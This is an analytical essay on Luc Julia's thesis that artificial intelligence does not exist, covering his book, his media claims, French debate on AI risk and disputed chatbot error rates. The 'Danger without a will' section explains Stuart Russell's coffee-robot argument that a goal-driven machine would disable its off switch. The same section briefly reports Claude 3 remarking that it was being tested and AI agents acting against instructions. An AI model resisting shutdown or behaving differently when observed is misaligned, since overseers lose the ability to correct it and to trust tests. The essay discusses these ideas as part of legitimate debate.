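# Luc Julia's "artificial intelligence does not exist" thesis and its critics

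## Luc Julia's career and the argument of his 2019 book

Luc Julia is a French-American engineer and computer scientist, born in Toulouse in 1966. His best-known claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) does not exist. He means that the systems sold as AI are tools made of rules and statistics, that the word "intelligence" does not fit them, and that machines that think like people or turn on their makers are Hollywood fiction. He put the claim in the title of a popular book in 2019 and has since repeated it in interviews, lectures and a French Senate hearing in June 2025. After the hearing, critics disputed his facts and parts of his CV.

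Julia studied mathematics and computer science at the Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris and earned his doctorate at the engineering school now called Télécom Paris. According to Télécom Paris' *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in artificial intelligence, joins Groupe Renault*, he began his career in 1994 at SRI International, a Californian research institute, where he created a centre for human-computer interaction, and later co-founded several start-ups. Thinkers50's *Luc Julia* lists his other posts: chief technologist at Hewlett-Packard, director of the voice assistant Siri at Apple, head of technology and innovation at a Samsung Electronics centre and, since 2021, chief scientific officer of the carmaker Renault. Press notices usually call him a co-creator of Siri, a description that became part of the 2025 dispute.

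The Paris publisher First Editions released *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas*, by Julia and the novelist Ondine Khayat, in January 2019, while Julia was a Samsung vice-president. The foreign-rights listing for Julia's *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives French sales of more than 10,000 copies. Julia translated the book into English himself, and *There is no such thing as artificial intelligence* came out in January 2020 with a foreword by Jean-Louis Gassée, a former Apple executive. Much of the book is memoir or forecast. The first part follows Julia from childhood to Silicon Valley, and the fourth imagines a day in 2040. The case against the term "artificial intelligence" takes up the second part and some of the third.

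### The name chosen in 1956

Julia and Khayat trace the trouble to a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1956. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, is credited with the term "artificial intelligence". The organisers conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it, and they hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in two months. The workshop led to some progress towards expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Julia calls the word "intelligence" a sham because it expressed what researchers wished computers could do. In *L’intelligence artificielle n’existe pas et la voiture autonome n’existera jamais*, a presentation of the book on French public radio, Colombain (2019) added that McCarthy and his colleague Marvin Minsky used the notion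 to win support for their work.

"Sham" is too strong a word for the term's use in 1956. The organisers wrote "conjecture" in their own proposal, and researchers often name a field after its aim. They plausibly wanted funding, since the document was a proposal, but that does not make their aim false. The complaint has more force against later uses of the term. When a company labels a product "artificial intelligence", buyers take the name of an old research goal for a description of the product.

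### How a machine learns from examples

Julia next argues that, whatever the name, the machines run on rules or on statistics. One rule might be that an animal with scales and no paws is a snake. To explain the statistical approach, he uses the perceptron, a learning algorithm that Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957, and a toy problem with two measurements, the number of paws and whether the animal has scales.

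For example, a program could compute an animal's "dog score" as its number of paws, minus 4 if it has scales, and use a standard curve, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), to turn the score into a probability. A dog scores 4, so the program answers "dog" with 98% probability. A snake scores −4, which gives 2%. The multipliers (1 for each paw, −4 for scales) are called weights, and the program learns them through training, so nobody has to enter them by hand. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program compares each answer with the correct label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over all the examples.

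A crocodile has four paws and scales. It scores 0, which corresponds to a 50% probability of being a dog, and Julia gives the same figure for a machine that has seen only dogs and snakes. That figure depends on the weights, however. With a weight of 2 for each paw instead of 1, the program still classifies the dogs and snakes correctly but gives the crocodile a 98% probability of being a dog. If anything, this helps his case, since it means a system can assign high confidence to a wrong answer about something outside its examples. His summary, that such machines are "parroting what they have been taught", is harder to accept, because the trained function also classifies dogs that were not among its examples.

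Modern networks stack many layers of such units, an approach called deep learning. Julia credits the revival of neural networks to the mass of data on the internet and to graphics processors, which the chipmaker Nvidia opened to programmers for general calculation in 2006. In Visionary Marketing's *Deep learning under Luc Julia's microscope* (2019), he explained that deep learning does away with labels because the data "will label itself". This blurs the difference between labelling data and choosing what to measure in it. The extra layers spare people from choosing measurements, such as the shape of a paw, but the usual image classifiers of the time still learned from labelled pictures. Julia made this point himself at a Paris conference in January 2020, where he said that cat owners had annotated their photographs online, according to Visionary Marketing's *Is augmented intelligence the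 future of artificial intelligence?*

A language model is better described as learning from data that supply their own labels. It is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it is the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which appeared almost four years after the book. The program cuts text into words or pieces of words and, given the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The real text already contains the right answer, so the same procedure of small corrections applies. The probability of a whole text is P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) and so on, where each factor is the probability of one piece given all the pieces before it. To write, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

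Julia's description therefore also applies to language models, which are numbers fitted to examples. Predicting text does not by itself involve checking a sentence against the world, and this is one source of hallucinations, the false statements that a language model presents as fact. The description leaves open how much a system of fitted numbers can do.

### One task at a time

Most of the book's second part describes famous machines. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which Julia and Khayat attribute to its memory of thousands of complete games and its ability to look further ahead than he could. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by processing 500 gigabytes of data a second, the equivalent of a million books. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after training on 30 million moves from 160,000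 games and then playing against a copy of itself. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages on Twitter and was shut down after 16 hours. Julia blames its designers and their data, and suggests they may have trained it on conversations from the American South of the 1950s.

He concludes that such systems each do the job people gave them and "don't invent anything new". AlphaGo is hard to reconcile with this claim. Julia himself writes that it won with methods "not at all human", and if so, it is hard to see which human supplied them. The problem is clearer with AlphaGo Zero, a later version that DeepMind announced in October 2017, more than a year before the book appeared. Opinions Libres' *Les conséquences pratiques d’AlphaGo Zero* recounts that it trained with no human data beyond the rules of Go. People still chose the game and the goal, but not the moves.

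Julia's stronger point in 2019 was that each AI system is narrow. A Go program, for example, could not answer a quiz question. He kept to this point after chatbots arrived. In Interactions' *Targeting intelligent AI regulation*, an interview from his Renault years, he compared AI systems, including generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code), to the hammer and screwdriver in a toolbox, each made for a particular problem. The comparison fits language models badly. A language model's basic training has one objective, predicting text, yet the same model translates, summarises, writes programs and answers quiz questions. Julia can call that one task only if he counts the training objective and ignores the uses.

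He also infers from the tour that people remain in control, since these systems are only what programmers decided they should be. In the book he strongly disagrees with those who say that nobody can explain the decisions of deep networks. Yet he told Visionary Marketing in 2019 that someone looking at the parameters a deep network has found may not understand their logic. The two statements are compatible if "explain" means that an engineer can recompute every step. But control also requires predicting what the system will do with a new case, and someone who cannot follow its logic cannot do that.

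### Cats, children and kilowatts

Julia's most quoted comparisons are of machines with children and brains. Julia and Khayat write that a machine needs "something like 100,000 cat images" to recognise a cat with 95% accuracy, while "psychologists tell us" that a child needs two. They cite no study for either number. In the January 2020 talk, the accuracy given for the same 100,000 images was 98%, which would mean less than half as many errors. These are best read as round numbers for an audience.

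Julia's comparison of two pictures with 100,000 reflects a real difference between children and machines but exaggerates it. A child who learns "cat" from two pictures has already spent a couple of years looking at solid, moving and furry things in all kinds of light, while the machine in his example starts from nothing. Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the field, saw this early. Kuperberg's lecture slides, *Algorithmes d’apprentissage*, credit him with observing that childhood is a long phase of learning and concluding that researchers should build a "child machine" and train it at length. A fairer test would show two pictures of cats to a network that had already trained on millions of other pictures. Children might well still do better, but Julia's figures don't show by how much.

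The energy figure is easier to trace. In IEN Europe's *Artificial Intelligence is a Fantasy*, an interview from his time at Samsung, Julia said that a machine needs "440kW / h" to play Go, and in the 2020 talk he compared 440 kWh with the 20 watts a human brain uses. Kilowatt-hours measure an amount of energy, while watts measure how fast it is used, so the comparison works only if the figure is 440 kilowatts, the power used by 22,000 brains.

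He gave no source on either occasion. The technology blogger Mattheij lists 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors at 200 watts each, which comes to exactly 440 kilowatts, although Mattheij himself wrote "approximately 1 MW". The match suggests, but does not prove, that Julia took his number from this list. The number is an estimate from a parts list, and other estimates differ. Malik (2018), in *AI needs power lots of it*, cites a comparison by Kaushik Roy of Purdue University that puts AlphaGo at 300 kilowatts, Watson at 200 and Deep Blue at 15.

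By any of these figures, AlphaGo used at least 15,000 times the power of Lee Sedol's brain, and it beat him four games to one. Inefficiency is weak evidence of which problems a machine can solve. It is a good reason to ask whether a use is worth its electricity, as Julia does when he contrasts playing Go with saving a life, and to look for methods that need less data, as he urged in London Speaker Bureau's *Exclusive Interview with Luc Julia, co-creator of the Apple voice assistant SIRI*.

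### "Augmented intelligence"

Julia prefers the name "augmented intelligence", which keeps the initials AI but presents it as a tool that extends human abilities. He described it to IEN Europe as mathematics and statistics in the service of people, helping them do their tasks faster and more pleasantly. In the book he adds that AI is there to make decisions easier, not to make them for us. He does not expect it to replace workers on a large scale, and calls an OECD forecast of 8% job losses absurd. He recalls that when robots entered Renault's factories in the 1960s, many of the skilled workers who lost their jobs quickly moved to other positions.

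The name "augmented intelligence" has its own problem, because it describes how Julia thinks people should use these systems, which isn't always how they are used. The same translation program can augment a translator who checks its drafts and replace another whose client now relies on the program alone. The book itself mentions systems that make decisions rather than help people make them. Julia and Khayat cite some 200 trillion decisions a day on Facebook, far too many for anyone to explain one by one, and note that automation increasingly extends to decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as who gets a loan.

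In *Du fétichisme des sémiomarchandises « parlantes » à l’asservissement machinique*, Richert (2019), a critic from the left, objected that this kind of talk reduces everything to good and bad uses by individuals who are supposedly in full control. He would rather ask who builds such assistants and what they gain from the data. This is a little unfair to the book, since Julia does ask whether Silicon Valley will keep the wealth that automation creates, although the new name does nothing to draw attention to that question.

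### What counts as intelligence

Julia's claim that AI does not exist depends on his definition of intelligence, which he discusses in the third part of the book. According to Hobeika Haddad's (2024) Arabic review, *لا وجود للذكاء الاصطناعي*, Julia defines intelligence primarily as the ability to create what did not exist before. He holds that whoever can do this also has a critical sense and can doubt, and that a machine working from the codes and data people gave it lacks these abilities. When London Speaker Bureau asked for his favourite quotation, he chose Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and added that AI does not exist because it does not think.

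Many AI researchers define intelligence differently, as the ability to achieve goals, regardless of what goes on inside the system. The wider the range of goals and circumstances a system can handle, the more intelligent it is. Turing had already moved in this direction with his test, in which a judge converses by screen with a person and a machine. TGS France (2023) stresses that he left out appearance and counted only cognitive performance. The mathematician Cédric Villani, who wrote the French government's 2018 report on AI, recalls in Regards' *L’IA rend fou* that he found the term extremely hard to define. He settled on a makeshift definition of AI as any electronic technique that automates a task one would have thought reserved for people.

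Deep Blue and AlphaGo each had a narrow kind of intelligence under the goal-based definition, by which AI has existed for decades, but neither program was intelligent under Julia's. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "intelligence" means, since the two sides can agree on every fact about how the programs work and still disagree about whether AI exists.

People who call a machine "intelligent" in the narrow sense may also take the word to mean that it understands, wants things or can be trusted, and Julia is right that the public often does. A letter in the French weekly *lundimatin* raises a related worry, that calling calculating machines intelligent reduces our idea of intelligence to calculation. Labourdette (2025), in *Trouble in Intelligence*, makes the opposite complaint, that both sides of the debate measure everything against the human being. Julia's definition is open to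 that charge when he appeals to "thinking" without saying how one would detect it. Creating something new, which a machine could do, is a better criterion because one can check whether anyone had already produced what the machine produces.

### Three claims in one title

"Artificial intelligence does not exist" can mean that the name is a bad one, that present systems lack human-like understanding, or that machines will never reach human abilities. Julia has argued for all three at one time or another. He made the claim about understanding to Interactions, saying that AI "that works like ours" does not exist, but that AI tools are better than we are at their given tasks. He told IEN Europe that nobody will ever reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do, "with these methods", and that researchers should look to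 biology and physics for other methods. According to the summary of AI Business' podcast *Siri Co-Creator Luc Julia Debunks Misconceptions About AI*, he argues without that condition that even quantum computers cannot bring AGI, because humanity has a "je ne sais quoi" that machines cannot duplicate.

A bad name does not limit what machines can do. If the Dartmouth group had called its subject "augmented intelligence", every program written since would run the same way. A lack of human-like understanding does not establish a limit either, because a machine may reach the same result another way, as AlphaGo did by Julia's own account. To show that there is a limit, Julia needs two more premises: that later machines will understand no more than present ones, and that some human work requires human-like understanding.

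For language models, the first of these has a respectable argument behind it. Lamoureux (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas*, reviews a different book, whose authors conclude that merely distributing words in a text gives no access to their meaning. On this view, a model trained only on words has nothing to connect them to. The usual reply is that predicting words well sometimes requires working out what they are about. For example, the surest way to predict the last line of a sum is to do the sum. We then need experiments to find out how far models go beyond surface patterns. Julia instead argues from the nature of statistics, telling Visionary Marketing that statistical systems "cannot come close to the functioning of our brains". But he also writes in his book that we do not know exactly how the brain works, which makes it hard to rule out that it is partly statistical.

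Julia is more persuasive when he argues from unexpected events. Hobeika Haddad retells an example from the third part of the book, in which a person crossing the road sees an old man fall and stops to help, while a machine programmed to cross the road keeps crossing. An engineer could add a rule about people who fall, but Julia argues, when discussing cars, that there will always be special cases and nobody can model every circumstance. A system fitted to past examples will fail on cases unlike those examples, as the toy classifier did with the crocodile, and more data will only change which cases it fails on.

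This is a serious argument, and it can be tested against experience. But people also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Machines will stay below human ability only if their failures remain worse than ours. Julia offers no measurement of this, and for driving he expects the opposite. Although he says that a fully autonomous car will never exist, he writes that autonomous cars will cause far fewer accidents than people do, and that he would rather trust his children to one than let them drive themselves.

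## A sceptic in the French media, 2019 to early 2025

In its blurb, First Editions pitched Julia's book to people who feared that nasty robots would take power and who wanted to hear another view. Julia had already spoken on the subject at the France is AI conference in 2018, in a talk called "Should we be afraid of Artificial Intelligence?" On 25 January 2019, in the book's first month, Colombain introduced him on the public radio station franceinfo as one of the fathers of Siri, a pioneer who was contradicting the marketing talk about AI.

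CESE's *Questions à Luc JULIA* (2019) records that by July the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an assembly of unions, employers and associations that advises the government, had questioned him for a planned opinion on AI. Automotive News Europe's *Renault hires co-inventor of Apple's Siri voice assistant to lead AI push* (2021) reports that he received the Légion d'honneur in 2020. Renault hired him in April 2021, describing him in its announcement as "a worldwide expert in artificial intelligence". Its chief executive, Luca de Meo, said that Julia would help turn Renault into a tech company that happens to build vehicles.

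His authority rested mostly on Siri, but accounts of his role in it varied widely. Colombain described him as one of its several fathers. The payments trade fair TRUSTECH (2024) told visitors that he "led the team that developed Apple's Siri". *ChatGPT, et après ?*, parliament's report on AI (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), called him simply the researcher behind Siri. ActuIA, a French trade publication on AI, noted that he spent only one year at Apple. Thinkers50 traces his claim further back, to SRI International, where he co-authored Siri's core patents with the engineer Adam Cheyer.

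Even by the most generous account of his career, Julia is an expert on voice interfaces with long experience of how technology companies build and sell products. That background equips him well to explain what a chatbot does, but it gives him no special authority on whether machines could one day match people at everything. Researchers with far longer records in machine learning disagree on that question.

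### The demand after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, business audiences wanted to know what it meant. In Le Cercle des économistes' 2023 interview *AI, work, new technologies*, Julia said that AI was no revolution, since "the only real revolution is that of 1789". He said AI had been evolving for 67 years and that if anything was new, it was the "chat" and not the "GPT", because anyone could now use AI in ordinary language without knowing how to code.

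This was reassuring, but he also gave warnings that still seem sound. He explained that such systems invent answers because their makers built them to always give one, and cited a lawyer whose ChatGPT-written plea relied on nonexistent cases. He expected generative AI to affect office work, particularly jobs that consist of producing documents, more than manual work. He predicted more work for journalists because the truth would be harder to establish.

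By 2024 he had a standard keynote, "Generative AI: Myths and Reality", which TRUSTECH advertised as an answer to "apocalyptic narratives". He wrote about myths surrounding AI and creativity for the French *Harvard Business Review* in 2024, and wrote columns for the business weekly *Challenges* in 2025. Delano's *There’s no point in developing these big ‘things’ like OpenAI* (2025), an interview notice from Luxembourg, listed him as a headliner of a conference on the economy that March. Much of his advice to these audiences was sensible whatever one thinks about AI's future. He told companies to learn what the tools can do, pick the tasks that would benefit, and not buy the latest technology for its own sake.

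### His case against a machine takeover

Julia rejects the idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. He told London Speaker Bureau that "there is no basis for a potential takeover of the machines" because, as he argued in his book, machines do only what people programmed them to do. He made the same point to Interactions using the hammer from his toolbox, which can drive a nail or smash someone's head, but in both cases "it's still a person holding the hammer handle". He told Le Cercle des économistes that man, not the technology, is evil.

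Julia thinks the dangers of AI all come from its users. He worries about deepfakes and wants rules on which tools are acceptable and how people use them. He finds the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act too coarse and too slow to change. For example, he considers facial recognition unacceptable for watching a whole population, but says surgeons could use it to repair faces. He would like the EU to clear that use within a month, but expects it to take three years.

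Julia blames the fear of AI on films and on people who make exaggerated promises. In the abstract of a talk at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, he wrote that "a few charlatans" have made us believe that machines could take power. One of his 2025 columns in *Challenges* was titled "Les fantasmes d'Elon Musk font des dégâts" (Elon Musk's fantasies are doing damage). He thinks the damage is to research, because unrealistic promises lead to disappointment and sponsors then abandon the whole field, as they did in the "AI winters" he described to IEN Europe.

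History supports Julia on this. Sabatou and colleagues recount that Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky gave it three to eight years. Funding fell soon afterwards. But Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that did happen, after 39. The founders' record is therefore a much better reason to distrust predicted dates than to think that something will never happen.

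### Danger without a will

Most researchers who worry about existential risk are concerned about machines' competence, not about machines waking up and hating us. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot sent to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time if nobody interferes, but somebody switches it off on the way one time in five. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If it first disables its off switch, the chance rises to 90%. A robot that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch.

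To do this, the robot needs to be good at comparing plans and to have a goal that leaves out the owner's wish to be able to stop it. It doesn't need feelings or a fear of death. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, since a switched-off machine rarely achieves its goal. Julia's point that machines do not think, whatever its merits in the dispute over the word "intelligence", does not refute this argument.

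Comparing AI to a hammer doesn't answer the worry either, because the worry is about machines that choose between plans, which a hammer doesn't do. Sabatou and colleagues quote a reply from the standard textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig: almost any technology can do harm in the wrong hands, but with superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, the wrong hands could belong to the technology itself.

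Julia could answer, correctly, that people still set the goal, but they don't write out the behaviour that follows from it in a trained system. Sabatou and colleagues give a small example from 2024. During a test, Anthropic's language model Claude 3 produced an unprompted remark that someone seemed to be testing it. This is awkward because developers rely on tests to find out how a model will behave when it is not being tested, though it is not evidence of consciousness. AI agents that acted against instructions in 2026 provided more serious cases.

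The argument also has a gap, because it concerns a machine that plans well over many steps in the real world, and no such machine existed in 2019. It gives no date or probability, and designers might find ways to build capable machines that accept being switched off. Julia had good reason to say that Siri would not take over the world, but his claim that there was no basis for a takeover at all was about future machines, and he supported it with a description of present ones.

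Julia's talk of charlatans became harder to defend in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and they had a commercial interest in AI. But so did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Their signatures don't prove that the risk is real, but they do show that the warnings didn't come only from film-makers and salesmen.

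### Where other French voices stood

Ifri (2024), the French institute of international relations, listed the "myth of the singularity" and the risk of human extinction among the stories that influence how AI is developed and regulated. The singularity is the hypothetical moment when machines overtake people in every ability. French experts who doubted these stories often sounded like Julia, but some held quite different views from his.

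LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Meta, told Sabatou and colleagues that AI was still very far from having common sense, understanding time and the physical world, or acting on its own goals. He thought the design behind ChatGPT brought AGI little closer, though he saw no obstacle to AGI in the long run. Julia shares LeCun's doubts about present methods but has ruled out AGI for good.

LeCun also defines intelligence differently. In a Le Point debate with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, he said it means perceiving a situation, planning a response and acting to achieve a goal. This is almost exactly the ability that worries Russell. Because LeCun expects machines to acquire it eventually, he cannot reassure people by saying that AI is only a tool, and has to argue that engineers will have the time and the means to make such machines safe.

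Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, attacked the idea of the singularity in *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017), two years before Julia's book. He objected, among other things, that a trend in computing power does not show that machines will acquire a will of their own. He suggested to Sabatou and colleagues that technology companies warn against their own products because the warnings help them sell further technologies, such as the brain implants of Musk's company Neuralink, which are supposed to keep people competitive with AI. Laurence Devillers, also a professor at the Sorbonne, made a similar argument in DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025). This may well be true of Musk, but it doesn't explain Bengio's warnings, and people who profit from warning about a danger can still be right about it.

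Others agreed with Julia more about how language models work than about what they would change. Villani wrote that ChatGPT was simply a sophisticated mathematical formula. But he called AI a revolution and found it hard to predict how much it would disrupt daily life.

Laurent Alexandre, an entrepreneur and essayist, gave the strongest warning. He told Sabatou and colleagues that strong AI could leave more and more people without a useful role in the economy, and that violence and a crisis of civilisation would follow. He saw four possible responses if AGI arrived: people could resign themselves to being overtaken, ban AI, confine it to a digital world where it cannot act on the physical one, or enhance their own brains. He thought the last was the most likely. In April 2026, according to Mind Map IA's account of a parliamentary hearing, he was still criticising Julia by name as too reassuring.

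Alexandre's remedy is unusual among people who fear AI. Siméon Campos, of the organisation SaferAI, expected AI to bring benefits in the short term but told the same parliamentarians that it would probably kill him. The association Pause IA, then led by Maxime Fournes, campaigned to halt the development of the most powerful systems. In 2024, the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, which Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs, began research, teaching and policy work on the risks.

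These groups had little influence in official circles. In September 2023 the government appointed a commission on AI whose members included both LeCun and Julia, and in March 2024 the commission published *IA : notre ambition pour la France* (AI: our ambition for France). A counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* (AI: our fears for France), accused the commission of ignoring the experts who warn of catastrophe. The complaint has some force, because two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning had signed the extinction statement, and the commission included the third, LeCun, who had not.

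Bengio had official backing elsewhere, as chair of the *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), whose advisory panel had members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD.

### Parliament's report of November 2024

The deputy Sabatou and the senators Chaize and Narassiguin wrote their report for parliament's office for evaluating science and technology. Their summary opens with the remark that AI feeds irrational anxieties as much as excessive expectations, which is similar to what Julia says in his keynotes. A section of the full report is headed "L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas", a phrase they credit to Julia.

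The parliamentarians give a different reason for the phrase than Julia does. They observe that once a machine solves a problem, people stop regarding the solution as intelligent, so the label "AI" keeps moving to whatever is still unsolved. Julia objects that the label promised too much from the start. The parliamentarians would prefer IA to stand for *informatique avancée* (advanced computing), because that would frighten people less. While at Samsung, Julia had similarly told IEN Europe that he also read AI as "advanced innovation".

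Sabatou and colleagues are more open to the possibility of AGI than Julia is. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking's argument that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. They also report that in 2023 a DeepMind system solved an open mathematical problem whose solution was not in its training data, which is hard to reconcile with Julia's view that AI invents nothing new. They write that AGI is "fairly probable" if systems keep improving as developers add data and computing power, though two pages later they write that it is possible but not at all certain.

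They then argue that the singularity is less probable than AGI, and existential risk less probable still. If each step requires the one before, this is correct, because the probabilities multiply:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(singularity | AGI) × P(catastrophe | singularity)

But the smaller probability can still be high. If the first two factors are 50% each and the last is 20%, the result is 5%, and few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The parliamentarians give no figures, so their ranking cannot show that the risk is small enough to set aside.

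They are weakest on the people who worry. They attribute most of the pessimism to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and to a habit of seeing machines as people. That describes Musk and Alexandre better than Russell, whose coffee robot argument depends on neither. They find Bengio's position more scientific but object that it still assumes an existential risk. Bengio had told them that he was agnostic about AGI, and his case for precaution requires only that nobody can rule out the danger, which they do not claim to do.

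The report therefore shares Julia's tone, and his distrust of grand predictions about AI, more than his conclusions. There is no sign that the tone came from him, and the same parliamentary office had already recommended demystifying AI in 2017, two years before his book came out.

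## The June 2025 Senate hearing and the dispute over his accuracy

Seven months after Sabatou and colleagues used his slogan as a heading, Julia appeared before the French Senate's economic affairs committee, chaired by Dominique Estrosi Sassone. The hearing was scheduled for 9.30 a.m. on Wednesday 18 June 2025. The notice to members, the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), describes him as the designer ("concepteur") of the voice assistant Siri, a specialist in AI and the scientific director of Renault. He was the only guest on the agenda that morning, and the Senate planned to stream the session live and keep the video online.

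Public Sénat, the Senate's television channel, apparently covered the hearing the next day. The summary of its programme *IA : "la question de l'impact environnemental est fondamentale"* mentions "the inventor of Siri", whom the Senate had received the day before to discuss the rise of AI. The title quotes an unnamed speaker calling AI's environmental impact a fundamental question. Neither the title nor the summary includes what Julia told the senators or what they asked him.

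A critical video set off the dispute in the summer of 2025. The newspaper Libération checked the criticisms on 22 August and found them partly exaggerated. That overall verdict does not show which of Julia's statements were wrong. The video's individual charges are unconfirmed, as is any reply from Julia, so it would be unfair to hold the charges against him.

Some of his later statements are easier to check. On 9 December 2025 he gave a lecture on the myths and realities of generative AI. A Paris school published a listener's notes on it, *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences Artificielles génératives* (Franklin Paris, 2025). The notes are a summary, so they are better evidence of his figures than of his exact words.

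### "Intelligence" in the sense of information

According to the notes, Julia said that "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" is ambiguous and means information. He argued that AI consists of statistical models built from data, and that data are information, so there is nothing intelligent about it. English does have this sense, as in "intelligence service".

The Dartmouth organisers used "intelligence" to mean mental ability, not information. Their proposal aimed to make machines use language, form concepts and solve problems then reserved for humans. If they had meant only information, they would have promised much less, and Julia would have had little to object to in his book.

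He also told the audience that the first AI was the Pascaline, the adding machine that Blaise Pascal invented in 1642. This fits his view of AI as a box of tools, but by that definition every pocket calculator is AI, and few people who argue about AI use the term that broadly.

### Is ChatGPT right 64% of the time?

One claim linked to the dispute is that ChatGPT answers correctly about 64% of the time. It is unconfirmed whether Julia told the senators this. The figure probably comes from a sound measurement that was turned into a misleading statistic.

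In *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT*, Bang, Cahyawijaya, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of the chatbot within months of its release, using small sets of problems in ten categories of reasoning, including logic, mathematics, spatial relations and common sense. Average accuracy across the categories was 64.33% in the first version of the paper and 63.41% in a revision. They concluded that ChatGPT was an unreliable reasoner, which was fair at the time.

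An average of this kind gives every category the same weight, whereas users ask some kinds of question far more often than others. Suppose a chatbot faces only two kinds of question. It gets 95% of simple factual questions right and 33% of spatial puzzles. The average over the two categories is

(95% + 33%) / 2 = 64%

Now suppose that 90 of a user's 100 questions are factual and 10 are puzzles. The share of correct answers is

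0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 33% = 88.8%

For a user with the opposite habits, it is 39.2%. All three calculations use the same chatbot and test results and differ only in the mix of questions. To get from the 64% to the share of everyday answers that are true, one would therefore need to know what people ask and how well the chatbot does on each kind of question. The 64% figure also describes a model from early 2023, which OpenAI had replaced several times by the summer of 2025.

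### The 40% error rate

According to Franklin Paris, Julia said in December that ChatGPT had a 40% error rate in September "2005" (an obvious misprint for 2025) and that AIs that do everything make an enormous number of errors.

The notes contain no source, but the month and the number both match a test by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. In September 2025 it reported that ChatGPT had repeated false claims in 12 of 30 answers, or 40%. NewsGuard had asked about ten false stories then circulating online, each in three ways: neutrally, in a leading way that assumed the story was true, and as someone trying to produce disinformation would.

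If this was Julia's source, he presented the result of a stress test as a general error rate. Every prompt concerned a known falsehood, and two thirds of them pushed the chatbot towards it. Ordinary requests, such as for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, are quite different. The sample was also small enough that, even if the 30 prompts had been drawn at random from all such prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

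The same test counts against his explanation. ChatGPT failed 40% of the prompts, while Anthropic's Claude failed 10% and Google's Gemini about 17%. All three systems are equally general, so doing everything can't explain the difference in their failure rates.

OpenAI came closer to measuring everyday use in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), which reported how often answers contained at least one major factual error. The test used prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. The rate was 20.6% for GPT-4o, the older default model, and 11.6% for GPT-5, or 4.8% when GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI was testing its own product, so the true rates may be higher, but its figures would have to be badly wrong to be compatible with 40%.

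Julia's case is stronger on news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The second figure is a good reason not to get the news from a chatbot, and Julia could have used it to make his point.

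Error rates also depend on how often a model declines to answer. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on short factual questions chosen to be difficult. One answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. The other answered 22% correctly but declined 52%, so it was wrong on only 26%. OpenAI blamed the usual way of scoring models, which gives no credit for "I don't know" and so rewards guessing. This supports Julia's 2023 claim to Le Cercle des économistes that chatbots invent answers because their makers built them to always give one. It also means that makers can reduce the number of wrong answers without increasing the number of correct ones.

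### More errors every year, and 99% with the right data

Julia told his audience that errors are increasing because AIs are now trained on text written by other AIs. Such training can indeed make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on human text, a second model on the first one's output, and so on. Rare facts and phrasings disappeared first, and after several generations the output was nonsense.

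That experiment largely replaced human text with machine text at each step, whereas developers normally add new data to the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse when the original data was kept and synthetic data accumulated alongside it. The web can still get worse as a source, but that doesn't mean each generation of models will make more mistakes than the last. GPT-5 made fewer than GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's figures.

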